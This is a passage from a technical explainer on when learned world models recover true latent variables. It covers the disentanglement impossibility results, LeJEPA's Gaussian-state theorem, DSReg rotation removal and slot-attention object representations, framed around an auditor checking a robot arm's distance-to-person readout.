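A theorem about all conceivable data might matter little in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), the leading approach to the problem at the time. A VAE's encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent variable, a second network reconstructs the image from a random sample of the resulting distribution, and a penalty keeps the latent variables close to standard Gaussians. The team implemented six methods that further encourage the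 latent variables to be separate, and trained each at six strengths with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for more than 12,000 models in all. The data sets contained simple images, such as flat shapes, toy objects and rendered cars, whose true factors were known.

The models were then scored on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

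The team found no reliable way for developers to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and the other quantities available during training showed no clear relation to the scores. The team also tried choosing settings on one labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere. With a new seed but the same data and measure, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the measure also changed. An extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models and eight data sets.

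*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) ranks training runs by how well they agree with one another. Across 5,400 models, this worked about as well as selection with labels. Agreement between runs is useful evidence that training favours a particular solution, but an auditor cannot use it to determine which variable represents the distance, or whether any does.

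The experiment also gives a reason not to overvalue separate variables, because models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer labels to recover the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by comparing a classifier's accuracy when trained on 100 labelled examples with its accuracy when trained on 10,000. They caution that few of their models separated the factors well, so better ones might have shown a benefit.

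All of this evidence comes from small image models from 2019, so it does not show how often a modern video model mixes distance with lighting. Even so, the effect of the seed is another reason to retest a readout after retraining.

### What the theorem leaves open

Mixing variables preserves their information. In the 45-degree example, the distance is exactly $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt 2$, so a linear readout recovers it perfectly, and without noise two well-chosen measurements would be enough to find the weights. The theorem applies to learning without labels. The workshop's depth scanners provide labels, so the auditor can still establish that a readout matches the concept, but only by using those measurements.

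Some mixtures need a nonlinear readout. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu et al., 2026) considers a model that replaces $z_1$ with $z_1 + z_2^2$ and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. The states $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, which share a first factor, become $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$. Subtracting the square of the model's second variable from its first recovers $z_1$, but no weighted sum of the two can do this in general.

The theorem also does not imply that training picks a solution at random. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues stress that it does not account for structure that real data may have. Biases in the model may also make training converge on the true variables instead of a mixture. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state such biases openly, since any method that works must rely on some.

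Rolínek and colleagues identified one of these biases in VAEs. Rotating the latent variables does not change the ideal training objective, but in practice developers have the encoder add noise to each variable separately because this is easy to compute. This choice favours variables whose effects on the image are locally at right angles to one another. Allen (2024) shows in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* that in the linear case it leaves only the order and sign of the variables undetermined, while an encoder with unrestricted Gaussian noise can end up at any rotation.

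This helps explain why VAEs often separate factors despite the theorem, but it gives an auditor of a world model limited assurance. The bias selects directions by their effect on pixels, so it may not select one that encodes a safety-relevant distance. The analysis also covers only VAEs with Gaussian noise, whereas DreamerV3 samples from discrete categories and V-JEPA 2 does not reconstruct images.

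Explicit assumptions can narrow the ambiguity further. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the Darmois construction treats observations as independent, and that the order of events in a time series adds constraints. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which a joint-embedding model recovers the latent state up to a rotation. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restricts how factors produce images and assumes that every combination of factors can occur in the data. The workshop might not meet that last condition if, for instance, people approach the arm only when the lights are on.

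## Assumptions that make latent variables recoverable

A learning method can recover the latent variables despite the impossibility theorem if an added assumption rules out the mixed solutions. The assumption may concern how the environment behaves, how the camera records it or how people collected the footage. The table lists six kinds of extra information that researchers have used. An auditor in the workshop could check part of each assumption with depth scanners, a light meter and staged scenes.

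| Extra information | Main assumption | What remains undetermined | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded label, such as the shift | The variables are independent within each shift, and their distributions differ enough between shifts | Order and scale, or a linear mixture if only the averages differ | Compare the spread and correlation of measured distance and lighting on each shift |
| The order of frames | Each variable evolves separately and at its own rate | Order and scale, plus mixtures of variables with equal rates | Measure how quickly each concept returns to its average |
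| Interventions | Each one changes how certain variables behave | Often a mixture of a variable with some of its causes | Change one thing on purpose and record which measurements respond |
| Paired views | Both views share some variables | Mixtures within the shared group and within the changed group | Confirm that the supposedly shared quantities stayed fixed |
| A Gaussian latent state | The variables are independent, Gaussian and equally persistent | A rotation | Plot the distributions of the measured concepts |
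| Different footprints in the image | No two variables affect exactly the same pixels | Order and sign | Map the pixels that each concept can affect |

All six also need the observations to determine the latent state. A single frame does not determine it when a colleague is hidden behind a cabinet. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) shows the effect of missing observations in a simulation. Removing more and more of the observed quantities lowered the model's mean correlation coefficient from 0.96 to 0.53. This score is 1 when every learned variable matches one true variable.

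### Labels and the order of events

Aapo Hyvärinen, Ilyes Khemakhem and others showed in 2019 and 2020 that a recorded label can make latent variables identifiable. The label $u$ could be the shift during which the camera took an image. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, explain such results through a single quantity,

$$\log p(z \mid u) - \log p(z \mid u_0),$$

which compares how likely a latent state is on two shifts. Recoding the latent variables changes both densities by the same factor, so the difference stays the same. Any two models that fit the images on every shift must therefore agree on it.

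In the running example of Yi and colleagues, each condition tilts the distribution of the latent state, $p(z \mid u) \propto q(z)\, e^{\langle \lambda(u), z \rangle}$. The difference in log density between conditions $u$ and $u_0$ is $\langle \lambda(u) - \lambda(u_0), z \rangle$ plus a constant, which is linear in $z$. If two models agree on enough of these linear functions, their latent states must be linear functions of each other. For two variables, such as distance and lighting, three shifts are enough if they tilt the distribution in different directions.

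A linear mixture can still include the 45-degree rotation. If the shifts change only the average distance and the average light level, the rotated variables remain independent Gaussians on every shift. Changes in spread can rule the rotation out. If the standard deviation of distance doubles on the night shift while that of lighting stays the same, the rotated variables each have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. A method that requires independence within each shift would reject them.

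The true variables must meet that requirement too. If people switch on a lamp whenever they approach the arm, distance and lighting are correlated on every shift, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The order of frames can replace the label. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that make the current latent state follow a structured distribution given the earlier ones. That structure can include the assumption that distance and lighting evolve separately, which rules out the rotation unless both persist at the same rate.

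Neither kind of guarantee automatically covers new conditions. Yi and colleagues show that models which agree on every observed condition also agree on an unseen one only if the relations between their latent distributions still hold there. For example, data from three weekday shifts do not determine how people will move on a Saturday open day unless the model includes an assumed rule connecting the two.

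### Interventions and paired views

An intervention changes how a variable's value is determined. A hard intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes, as when an engineer fixes the lamps at 500 lux regardless of the time of day. A soft intervention changes how those causes affect the variable but keeps some of their influence. For example, a manager might ask people to stand further back, but their distance would still depend on the job they are doing.

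*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares various results on how far latent variables can be recovered. Chandler Squires and colleagues (2023) assume that the variables influence one another linearly, that the observations are weighted sums of those variables and that each intervention targets one variable. They recover each variable up to a mixture with its ancestors, the variables that directly or indirectly influence it. If the current job influences how close people stand, the learned "distance" may therefore contain some information about the job.

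Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) allow more complicated observations, but they need hard interventions and must know which data sets share a target. Ng and colleagues prove that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which data sets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling, which is a lot to assume before the variables have been identified.

Their own theorem allows soft interventions on several unknown variables at once. It assumes instead that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, and that the data contain enough different environments. A learned variable may still include any direct causes of the true variable that also directly affect everything the true variable affects. If distance affects nothing else in the model, the variable learned for it may include all of its direct causes.

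Paired views show the same situation twice with something changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) and Brehmer and colleagues (2022) prove results about recovering latent variables from such pairs. Li, Sun and colleagues require the learned variables to match across the pair, except for the one that was changed and any it influences. An engineer could make pairs for lighting by flicking a switch. Pairs for distance are harder to make because a person who steps closer also changes posture, so a mannequin on a rail would work better.

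Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that interventions and views of this kind require some control over how the data arise. They use neither and pursue the weaker goal of separating the variables relevant to a task from the rest. This may suit an auditor who cares about a few concepts, but the relevant variables can remain mixed with one another.

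### Actions as interventions

A world model already receives one kind of intervention, the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues prove that these can be enough to recover every variable up to order and rescaling. In their setting, each of $d$ latent variables has its own rule for changing, and the action may alter that rule. Let $q_i$ be the logarithm of the probability density of variable $i$'s next value $s_i$. For each action, they collect $2d$ numbers, the slope and the curvature of every $q_i$:

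$$w(a) = \left(\frac{\partial q_1}{\partial s_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial q_d}{\partial s_d},\ \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial s_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 q_d}{\partial s_d^2}\right).$$

There must be $2d + 1$ actions for which the differences $w(a_j) - w(a_0)$ are linearly independent. The training objective must also reward keeping information, to prevent collapse.

Having many commands is not enough to meet this condition. With Gaussian noise, the curvature of $q_i$ is $-1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ measures the uncertainty about the variable's next value. If commands change only the average next value, the curvature stays constant and the condition fails. In simulations, recovery got worse when commands changed only the averages or only the uncertainties. It improved with the number of distinct commands, from a score of 0.86 with five to 0.96 with fifty.

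A more basic problem in the workshop is that commands move the arm but hardly affect how people walk and don't affect the lamps at all. The entries of $w$ for distance and lighting are then the same for every command, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the concept that matters most. The engineer would need other interventions, such as having volunteers walk on randomly timed cues while someone varies the lights.

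Liu and colleagues also found a model that kept nearly all the information about the true state but mixed the variables together. On one robotic task, a nonlinear readout of an earlier JEPA recovered the true state with an $R^2$ of 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The score for matching individual variables was only 0.485.

### Why LeJEPA recovers a Gaussian state

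LeJEPA is a joint-embedding method that needs neither labels nor actions. It brings the latent states of related images close together and makes the latent states as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, David Klindt, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero (2026) prove when this recovers the true variables.

They assume $N$ independent standard Gaussian variables $z$ and an unknown function $g$ that turns them into an image. A second view, such as a later video frame, shows a state $z'$. Each of its variables $z_i'$ equals $\rho z_i$ plus fresh Gaussian noise of variance $1-\rho^2$, which keeps the total variance at 1. The number $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between the views. If $f$ is the encoder, then $h = f \circ g$ takes true states to learned ones. Training solves

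$$\min_h\ \mathbb E\,\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal N(0, I_N).$$

The constraint fixes the variance of each learned variable at 1, so the loss equals $2N - 2\sum_i \mathbb E[h_i(z')h_i(z)]$. Minimising the loss makes each learned variable as correlated as possible between the two views.

Nonlinear distortions lower that correlation. The variable $z_i$ itself has a correlation of $\rho$ between views. For its square, the transition gives

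$$\mathbb E[z_i'^2 - 1 \mid z_i] = \rho^2 (z_i^2 - 1),$$

so the correlation is only $\rho^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$, that is 0.81 instead of 0.90. The general argument uses Hermite polynomials, which split any function of Gaussian variables into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If these parts account for fractions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of a learned variable's variance, its correlation between views is

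$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \le \rho.$$

Equality holds only if $w_1 = 1$, which means the learned variable is linear. A variable that was half linear and half quadratic would reach only 0.855. The loss is therefore at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and it reaches this minimum exactly when $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard lemmas.

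For an auditor, this means that a linear readout can recover each true variable. A concept computed from those variables may still need a nonlinear readout. For example, if the true variables are each person's two floor coordinates, a person's distance to the arm's base is the square root of a sum of squares, and the nearest person's distance is the minimum of several such distances.

The paper also proves that planning works equally well in the rotated space, provided the costs stay the same under every rotation. The speed rule does not stay the same because it depends on one particular quantity, so the auditor still needs labels.

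### Why the distribution has to be Gaussian

The second theorem is a converse. Suppose the variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a deterministic step plus noise. If training always yields a linear function of the variables, their distribution must be Gaussian.

The proof looks for the feature $\varphi$ of a variable that is most predictable from one view to the next. For a variable with density $p$ that drifts under constant noise, this feature satisfies

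$$\varphi'' + (\log p)'\,\varphi' = -\lambda\varphi$$

for the smallest positive $\lambda$. If $\varphi(z) = z$, the equation reduces to $(\log p)' = -\lambda z$. Then $\log p$ is a downward parabola in $z$, which is the Gaussian density.

For other distributions, the most predictable feature still only rises or only falls as the true variable increases, but it follows a curve. Suppose distances are spread evenly between 1 and 5 metres, and training constrains only the variances and correlations of the learned variables. The equation then gives a section of a cosine wave that is nearly flat at both ends. A half-metre step in the middle of the range changes the feature about five times as much as a step from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The model would represent distance most coarsely near the arm, where the speed rule needs precision. A readout that allows for the curve could correct this if the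 latent state has little noise.

The Gaussian is unique only if the latent variables can take any real value. Joint angles and compass directions are circular. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) extends the theory to such cases and proves that a uniform distribution over a sphere also allows recovery up to a rotation, if training uses that distribution as its target. The developer must know the shape of the latent space in advance to choose the right target.

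### The Reacher experiment

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The true state is two angles, and the encoder receives 64-by-64-pixel images. In one condition, the pairs of angles came from the Gaussian random process that the theorem assumes, and in the other, from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent controlled the arm.

Linear recovery reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 with the random process when the views were highly correlated, but only 0.67 when the correlation was 0.3. The overall score never exceeded 0.5 with the agent's trajectories, whether the paired frames were 1 or 64 steps apart.

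The overall score measures how well the true angles predict the latent state. An auditor works in the opposite direction, and there the results were more varied:

| Steps between frames | Overall score | Reading the shoulder angle | Reading the wrist angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With frames one step apart, a linear readout could track the shoulder but recovered nothing about the wrist. Successive frames were so similar that they carried little information about which features persist. Neighbouring frames from a camera that films ten images a second may also be too close together. Because a readout can track one joint and miss another, an auditor should test each concept separately.

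The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the agent's behaviour. All the encoders were tested on images with randomly drawn angles, so those trained on the agent's data were also being tested on unfamiliar poses. The agent's data also broke several assumptions at once: the wrist spent much of its time in two positions, the joints moved at different rates, and the angles wrapped around or hit limits.

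Nicollier and colleagues provide evidence about one of these causes. They drew Reacher's angles uniformly at random, with no agent involved, and a Gaussian target still gave an $R^2$ of only 0.49. Part of the reason is that their Gaussian representation had two numbers, while describing two angles linearly takes four, the sine and cosine of each. A target with the right shape reached 0.996 in five of ten runs, but the other five averaged 0.60. In a separate test with 128 latent dimensions, which gave the Gaussian target enough numbers, it scored 0.79, and a target with the right shape scored 0.97.

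Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. A robot arm can explore this way in an empty room, but people working in a workshop will move more like the trained agent, with favourite positions and regular routes.

### Removing the rotation

Even when LeJEPA works perfectly, its variables can be mixtures of the underlying latent variables. Hua and colleagues show that sufficiently diverse pairs of views can separate the part of the latent state that stays the same across a pair from the part that changes. This does not separate the variables within each part.

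Zheng and colleagues aim to recover every variable with DSReg. A rotation does not change the distribution of a Gaussian state, so they look at how the state affects the image. The footprint of a latent variable is the set of observed quantities, such as pixels, that it can influence. Their main condition, Structural Diversity, requires every variable to have a different footprint:

$$S_i \neq S_j \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

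Footprints may overlap or contain one another. Suppose an image has ten patches, a person's movement can affect four of them, and the lighting affects all ten. A model with a separate variable for each has 14 links between variables and patches. After the 45-degree rotation, both variables affect all ten patches, so there are 20 links. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the separate variables.

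The proof needs one further condition, that the effects of different variables on a patch never cancel out across all states. Under both conditions, every rotation with the fewest links recovers the true variables up to order and sign. The algorithm approximates this in four steps:

1. Train LeJEPA, rescale its latent variables so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, and freeze the encoder.
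2. Pick $m$ sample states as anchors.
3. Around each anchor, fit a linear regression that predicts the observations from nearby latent states. Its coefficients $B_a$ estimate how each latent variable affects each pixel.
4. Find the rotation $R$ that minimises $\frac{1}{m}\sum_a \lVert B_a R^\top \rVert_1$, the average total size of the coefficients.

The last step adds up the sizes of the links instead of counting them, because a sum is much easier to minimise. The sum and the count can in principle favour different rotations. Zheng and colleagues also prove that small errors in the estimated effects move the best rotation only slightly, but their proof is for a version that counts links above a threshold, not for the sum that the algorithm uses.

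In tests, encoders trained on images of rendered scenes did as well after this rotation as after one fitted with the true labels. Methods that used only the latent states, such as ICA, left the variables mixed. But DSReg cannot repair an encoder that has failed to recover the state linearly. This limited the result on a data set of simple shapes, where the encoder only partly met that requirement. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

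The method cannot separate two variables that affect exactly the same patches. If lighting and movement both affected all ten patches, the separate and rotated versions would each have 20 links. DSReg would still recover the pair as a group.

This would happen often in the workshop. A footprint includes every pixel that a variable can affect in any state, and both of a person's floor coordinates affect the same pixels as that person walks around. Mixing those two coordinates is harmless because the distance depends on both. But two people who use the same floor area also share a footprint, so all four of their coordinates could be mixed together. A readout could still compute the nearest distance from the four numbers, but an engineer could not edit one person's position by changing two of them. An auditor can check for this by comparing the estimated footprints of the learned variables.

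### Whether the assumptions hold for natural video

Klindt and colleagues give two reasons to expect latent variables to be Gaussian. For a given mean and covariance, a Gaussian distribution requires the fewest additional assumptions, and sums of many small influences tend towards a Gaussian. They acknowledge that these are arguments, not evidence, and that no one can tell from observations alone whether real latent variables are Gaussian.

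Most of the workshop's concepts do not appear to fit these assumptions. The number of people is a whole number that jumps when someone enters. Distance cannot be negative, and the lamps are usually either on or off. A walking person's next position depends on their speed as well as their current position, so these variables do not evolve independently. The room also empties at night, which breaks the assumption that the distribution stays the same over time. Measurements can show that these concepts are not Gaussian, although another description of the same scene might be closer to Gaussian.

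The evidence from natural data comes from still images, so it does not cover how variables change from frame to frame. Klindt and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read annotated factors from encoders that had learned from photographs. Average balanced accuracy was 0.68 for LeJEPA, 0.59 for DINO (another method trained on the same images), and 0.56 for raw pixels. The factors were easiest to read from LeJEPA's features, but recovery was far from exact.

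Their reply to such doubts is that the guarantee weakens gradually. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the learned variables are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. Then some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

A low loss guarantees less when the two views are more similar. With $\rho = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.0095$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $D$ is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same training errors, the bound rises to 0.76.

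This theorem covers imperfect training but still assumes that the true variables are Gaussian, so it does not resolve the objection that a workshop's variables are not. Simulations by Klindt and colleagues, which varied the shape of the true distribution, provide better support. Recovery was best for the Gaussian, and with LeJEPA's full constraint it stayed high over a fairly wide range of other shapes. However, the Reacher results show that recovery can fall a long way when several assumptions fail together.

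The bound also limits only the average error. An average squared error of 0.12 allows an error of 11 standard deviations in one of every 1,000 frames, and those frames could be the ones in which somebody crouches beside the arm.

The theorems further assume that the encoder outputs as many numbers as there are true variables, which nobody knows for a real room. In simulations with eight true variables, an encoder with fewer outputs kept some directions of the latent state and lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues leave open which directions it keeps. They do offer a check that needs no labels. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the latent state along its principal directions, the participation ratio

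$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

equalled the number of outputs until that number reached eight, and fell below it afterwards. If the ratio for the workshop model were close to 512, the model might have too few latent variables for everything in the room, and the distance to a person could be among the things it left out.

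## Using object slots as the units of an audit

The workshop's speed rule is about people, so an auditor would benefit if the model kept a separate block of latent variables, called a slot, for each person. Suppose the 512 numbers formed eight slots of 64. The auditor could then fit a single distance readout $q$, apply it to every slot that a second readout classifies as a person, and take the smallest result. An engineer could remove one person from a predicted scene by deleting that person's slot. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) notes that predictions would also be easier to inspect, because they show how the model expects each object to move.

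The design provides only the blocks. What each one holds depends on training, which usually involves no labels for people or anything else.

### How slot attention divides an image

Most current designs use a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A network first turns the image into feature vectors $x_i$, one for each location. The slots start as random vectors from a single learned Gaussian distribution. Each round then has three steps:

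1. Compute a score $M_{ij}$ for how well feature $i$ matches slot $j$, and convert each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: $A_{ij} = e^{M_{ij}} / \sum_l e^{M_{il}}$.
2. Give each slot a weighted mean of the features, $u_j = \sum_i A_{ij}\, v(x_i) / \sum_i A_{ij}$, where $v$ is a learned linear map.
3. Update each slot from $u_j$ with a small recurrent network.

The slots compete in the first step, since a larger share for one leaves less for the others. If a feature from a person's shoulder scores 2, 1 and 0 against three slots, its shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The update then makes the first slot more like the shoulder. If that slot's score rises to 4 in the next round and the other scores stay the same, its share rises to 0.94. Locatello and colleagues trained with three rounds. After the first, a slot could still cover parts of several objects, but by the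 second the slots had begun to specialise.

A decoder turns each slot separately into an image $\hat x_k$ and a mask $m_k$. The masks add up to 1 at every pixel, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_k m_k \odot \hat x_k .$$

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction, but the model does not always learn to find objects. In one of five runs on images of Tetris-like shapes, it cut the picture into stripes. The reconstruction error was much higher in that run, so a developer could have spotted the problem.

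All slots share the same networks, so any slot can hold any object. An auditor can therefore use one readout for all of them, but cannot assume that slot 3 will hold the same person tomorrow.

### From one frame to the next

In video, each slot should stay with its object. Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026), in *iSEE*, describe the usual procedure as a prediction followed by a correction:

$$S_t^p = P(S_{t-1}^c), \qquad S_t^c = C(h_t, S_t^p).$$

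The predictor $P$ predicts the slots for the next frame. The corrector $C$ then runs slot attention on the new image features $h_t$, starting from the predicted slots. SlotContrast, a 2025 method that several later systems build on, also trains each slot to resemble its own previous version more than it resembles any other slot.

Models that encode frames separately need another way to keep track of which slot holds which object. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) reorders each frame's slots, which come out in random order, to match the predicted slots as closely as possible. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov et al., 2026) starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. Its controller also gives every slot a "causality score", which the paper describes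 as a learned measure of relevance, not an identified causal effect. An auditor should not take such a score as evidence that the model has found what causes an accident.

To predict the next slots, GOLeWM first combines information from the action and all the slots at one moment, so that objects can affect one another. It then combines information across each slot's history and outputs a change to add to each slot.

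### When theory guarantees one object per slot

Under some assumptions about scenes, a model can recover objects without labels. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved the first result of this kind in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. Let $I_k(z)$ be the pixels that depend on slot $k$ in scene $z$. Their first assumption, compositionality, is that no pixel depends on two slots:

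$$I_k(z) \cap I_j(z) = \varnothing \quad \text{for } k \neq j.$$

Their second, irreducibility, keeps two unrelated things out of one slot. However one divides an object's pixels into groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, the groups must share some information, such as the object's position. If $J_S$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in $S$ with respect to the latent variables, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank} J_{S_1 \cup S_2} < \operatorname{rank} J_{S_1} + \operatorname{rank} J_{S_2}.$$

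If the encoder is also invertible and the decoder compositional, each learned slot is an invertible function of exactly one true slot. The proof relies on the slots' limited capacity. Suppose a scene has two objects with three properties each, and the model has two slots of three numbers each. A slot that held one whole object and part of the other would need more than three numbers. Moving the excess to the other slot would make some pixels depend on both slots, and dropping it would make the scene impossible to reconstruct.

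The guarantee does not require the objects to be independent, so it still holds if people tend to approach the arm in pairs. It can also apply to two people who use the same floor area, whom DSReg cannot separate, because Brady and colleagues let the sets $I_k(z)$ change from scene to scene. The two people only have to occupy different pixels at any one time.

A real workshop breaks the theorem's assumptions. When one person stands partly in front of another, the pixels along the border depend on both. Reflections and translucent objects also make a pixel depend on two slots, and the lamps affect the same pixels as the people do. The theorem also requires the model to have exactly as many latent variables as the scene has true ones, and most practical models have more.

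Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) allow objects to affect the same pixel, provided that their contributions add up. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, the decoder is a sum over blocks $B$ of latent variables:

$$f(z) = \sum_B f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

If each $f^{(B)}$ is sufficiently nonlinear, perfect reconstruction identifies the blocks up to their order and an invertible change within each block. For two balls moving in a plane, the model separates the balls but may mix each ball's two coordinates. Such a decoder can also draw both balls high in the image even if the training data never showed that combination. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) studies when both the encoder and the decoder generalize to new combinations of objects.

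These proofs do not cover the decoder in slot attention. Its masks must add up to 1, so each mask depends on every slot and the decoder is not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues also exclude scenes with a varying number of objects and scenes with indistinguishable objects, which could include two workers in the same overalls and helmets.

### What segmentation scores measure

Without a guarantee, developers usually judge slots by their masks. The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures how often the masks and the true objects agree on whether two foreground pixels belong together. It is corrected for chance, so random masks score 0 and perfect ones score 1. Mean best overlap (mBO) pairs each true object with the mask that overlaps it best, divides the area they share by the total area they cover, and averages the results.

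FG-ARI can stay high even when a model loses a small object. Suppose an image shows the arm (9,000 pixels), a standing worker (5,000) and the visible part of a person crouching beside the arm (400). A model that puts the crouching person in the arm's slot, and gets everything else right, still has an FG-ARI of 0.93, but its mBO is only 0.67 because mBO counts every object equally. FG-ARI also doesn't penalize masks that spill onto the floor. On LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which objects hide one another, Paudel and colleagues measured an FG-ARI of 94.2 out of 100 for SlotContrast but an mBO of only 21.5.

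Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* whether higher scores lead to better planning. They trained the same kind of dynamics model on versions of a SlotContrast encoder from different stages of its training, and used the same planner throughout. In the main task, PushT, a round pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. Planning success correlated closely with FG-ARI ($r = 0.96$) and mBO ($r = 0.94$), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good. The best version succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.7 per cent for a model with the older VideoSAUR encoder, whose slots broke objects up and mixed them with the background.

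This is good evidence that slot quality matters for control, but later versions of the encoder were also trained for longer, and other improvements could have contributed. Good planning also does not prove that the slots are good. The VideoSAUR model reached 85.3 per cent when it received the pusher's own position as an extra input and had to predict hidden slots during training. In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the relationship between slot quality and control levelled off early. The large arm dominated both scores, and the small cube contributed little even though it mattered for the task.

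Nazirjonov and colleagues also changed the appearance of the PushT scene after training. The slot model was the most robust to new object colours. Performance fell moderately for a model that used similar pretrained features without slots and sharply for one trained from scratch, so much of the robustness probably came from the pretrained features. Every model failed when the objects had new shapes, since a new shape changes how objects move on contact.

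How a slot is organised also matters for prediction. Paudel and colleagues split each slot into an appearance part and a position part and used the change in position as the action. Over ten predicted frames, their predicted masks scored 3.9 FG-ARI points below masks computed from the real frames. With SlotContrast's undivided slots, the gap was 9.4 points.

### What a slot contains besides its object

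A mask shows which pixels a slot covers, but the slot can also store other information. Donninelli and Panizon fitted linear readouts to the individual slots of GOLeWM, a model that succeeded in 92.9 per cent of attempts on average across four control tasks. For PushT, the table gives the correlation between the readout and the true value. A correlation of 1 is perfect.

| What the slot's mask covers | Pusher position | Block position | Block angle |
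|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.999 | 0.873 | 0.526 |
| Block | 0.688 | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| Part of the block | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.677 |
| Background | 0.676 | 0.884 | 0.397 |

The pusher's slot predicts the block's position fairly well, and so does the background slot, even though the background slot accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of the variation in the latent state. Some of this accuracy may arise only because the pusher is usually near the block. To find out, an auditor would need scenes in which the pusher and block move independently.

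Brady and colleagues found similar signs of leakage in three kinds of model trained on images of simple shapes. They matched each slot to one object and checked how well the other objects could be predicted from it. The slots contained some information about other objects. The decoders presumably did not use this information, since masks can stay accurate despite such leakage. In the workshop, an engineer who deleted a person's slot might leave traces of that person in the remaining slots, and these could still influence the prediction.

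A slot can also lack something the specification needs. It could outline a person perfectly without recording which way they are walking, and this would not lower either score. In *Lost in the Slots* (2026), slots did consistently worse than the full grid of features from pretrained vision models on visual reasoning and related tasks, partly because encoding an image into slots can discard useful information.

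### Split, merged and swapped people

One object can occupy several slots. In *SOLD* (2024), a world model for robot manipulation, three slots captured different parts of the same robot. If a worker's torso and outstretched arm were in separate slots, the torso's slot might put the worker 1.3 metres from the robot arm's base when the worker's hand was only 0.8 metres away. The audit would miss the hand if the readout that identifies people rejected the slot containing only the worker's arm, and it would count two people if the readout accepted both slots.

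Several objects can also share a slot. The encoder that Nazirjonov and colleagues used put the robot arm and its shadow in one slot. Two people carrying a bench might also share a slot, because they move as a unit. If they were 0.8 and 2.4 metres away and the readout returned the average, 1.6 metres, the arm would keep its speed. Merging is unavoidable when there are more objects than slots. Locatello and colleagues could add slots after training, and a model trained on scenes with at most six objects still segmented scenes with up to ten well. But many of the world models here, including GOLeWM, use a fixed number of slots.

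A slot can stop representing its object when something blocks the view. On LA-CATER, SlotContrast returned a reappearing object to its original slot after only 32 per cent of occlusions, despite its FG-ARI of 94.2. Paudel and colleagues trace this to the weighted mean in slot attention. If a hidden object's slot gets an attention share of only 0.001 from each of two image features, dividing by the total still gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The slot therefore receives a full update from whatever is now visible, which overwrites its information about the hidden object.

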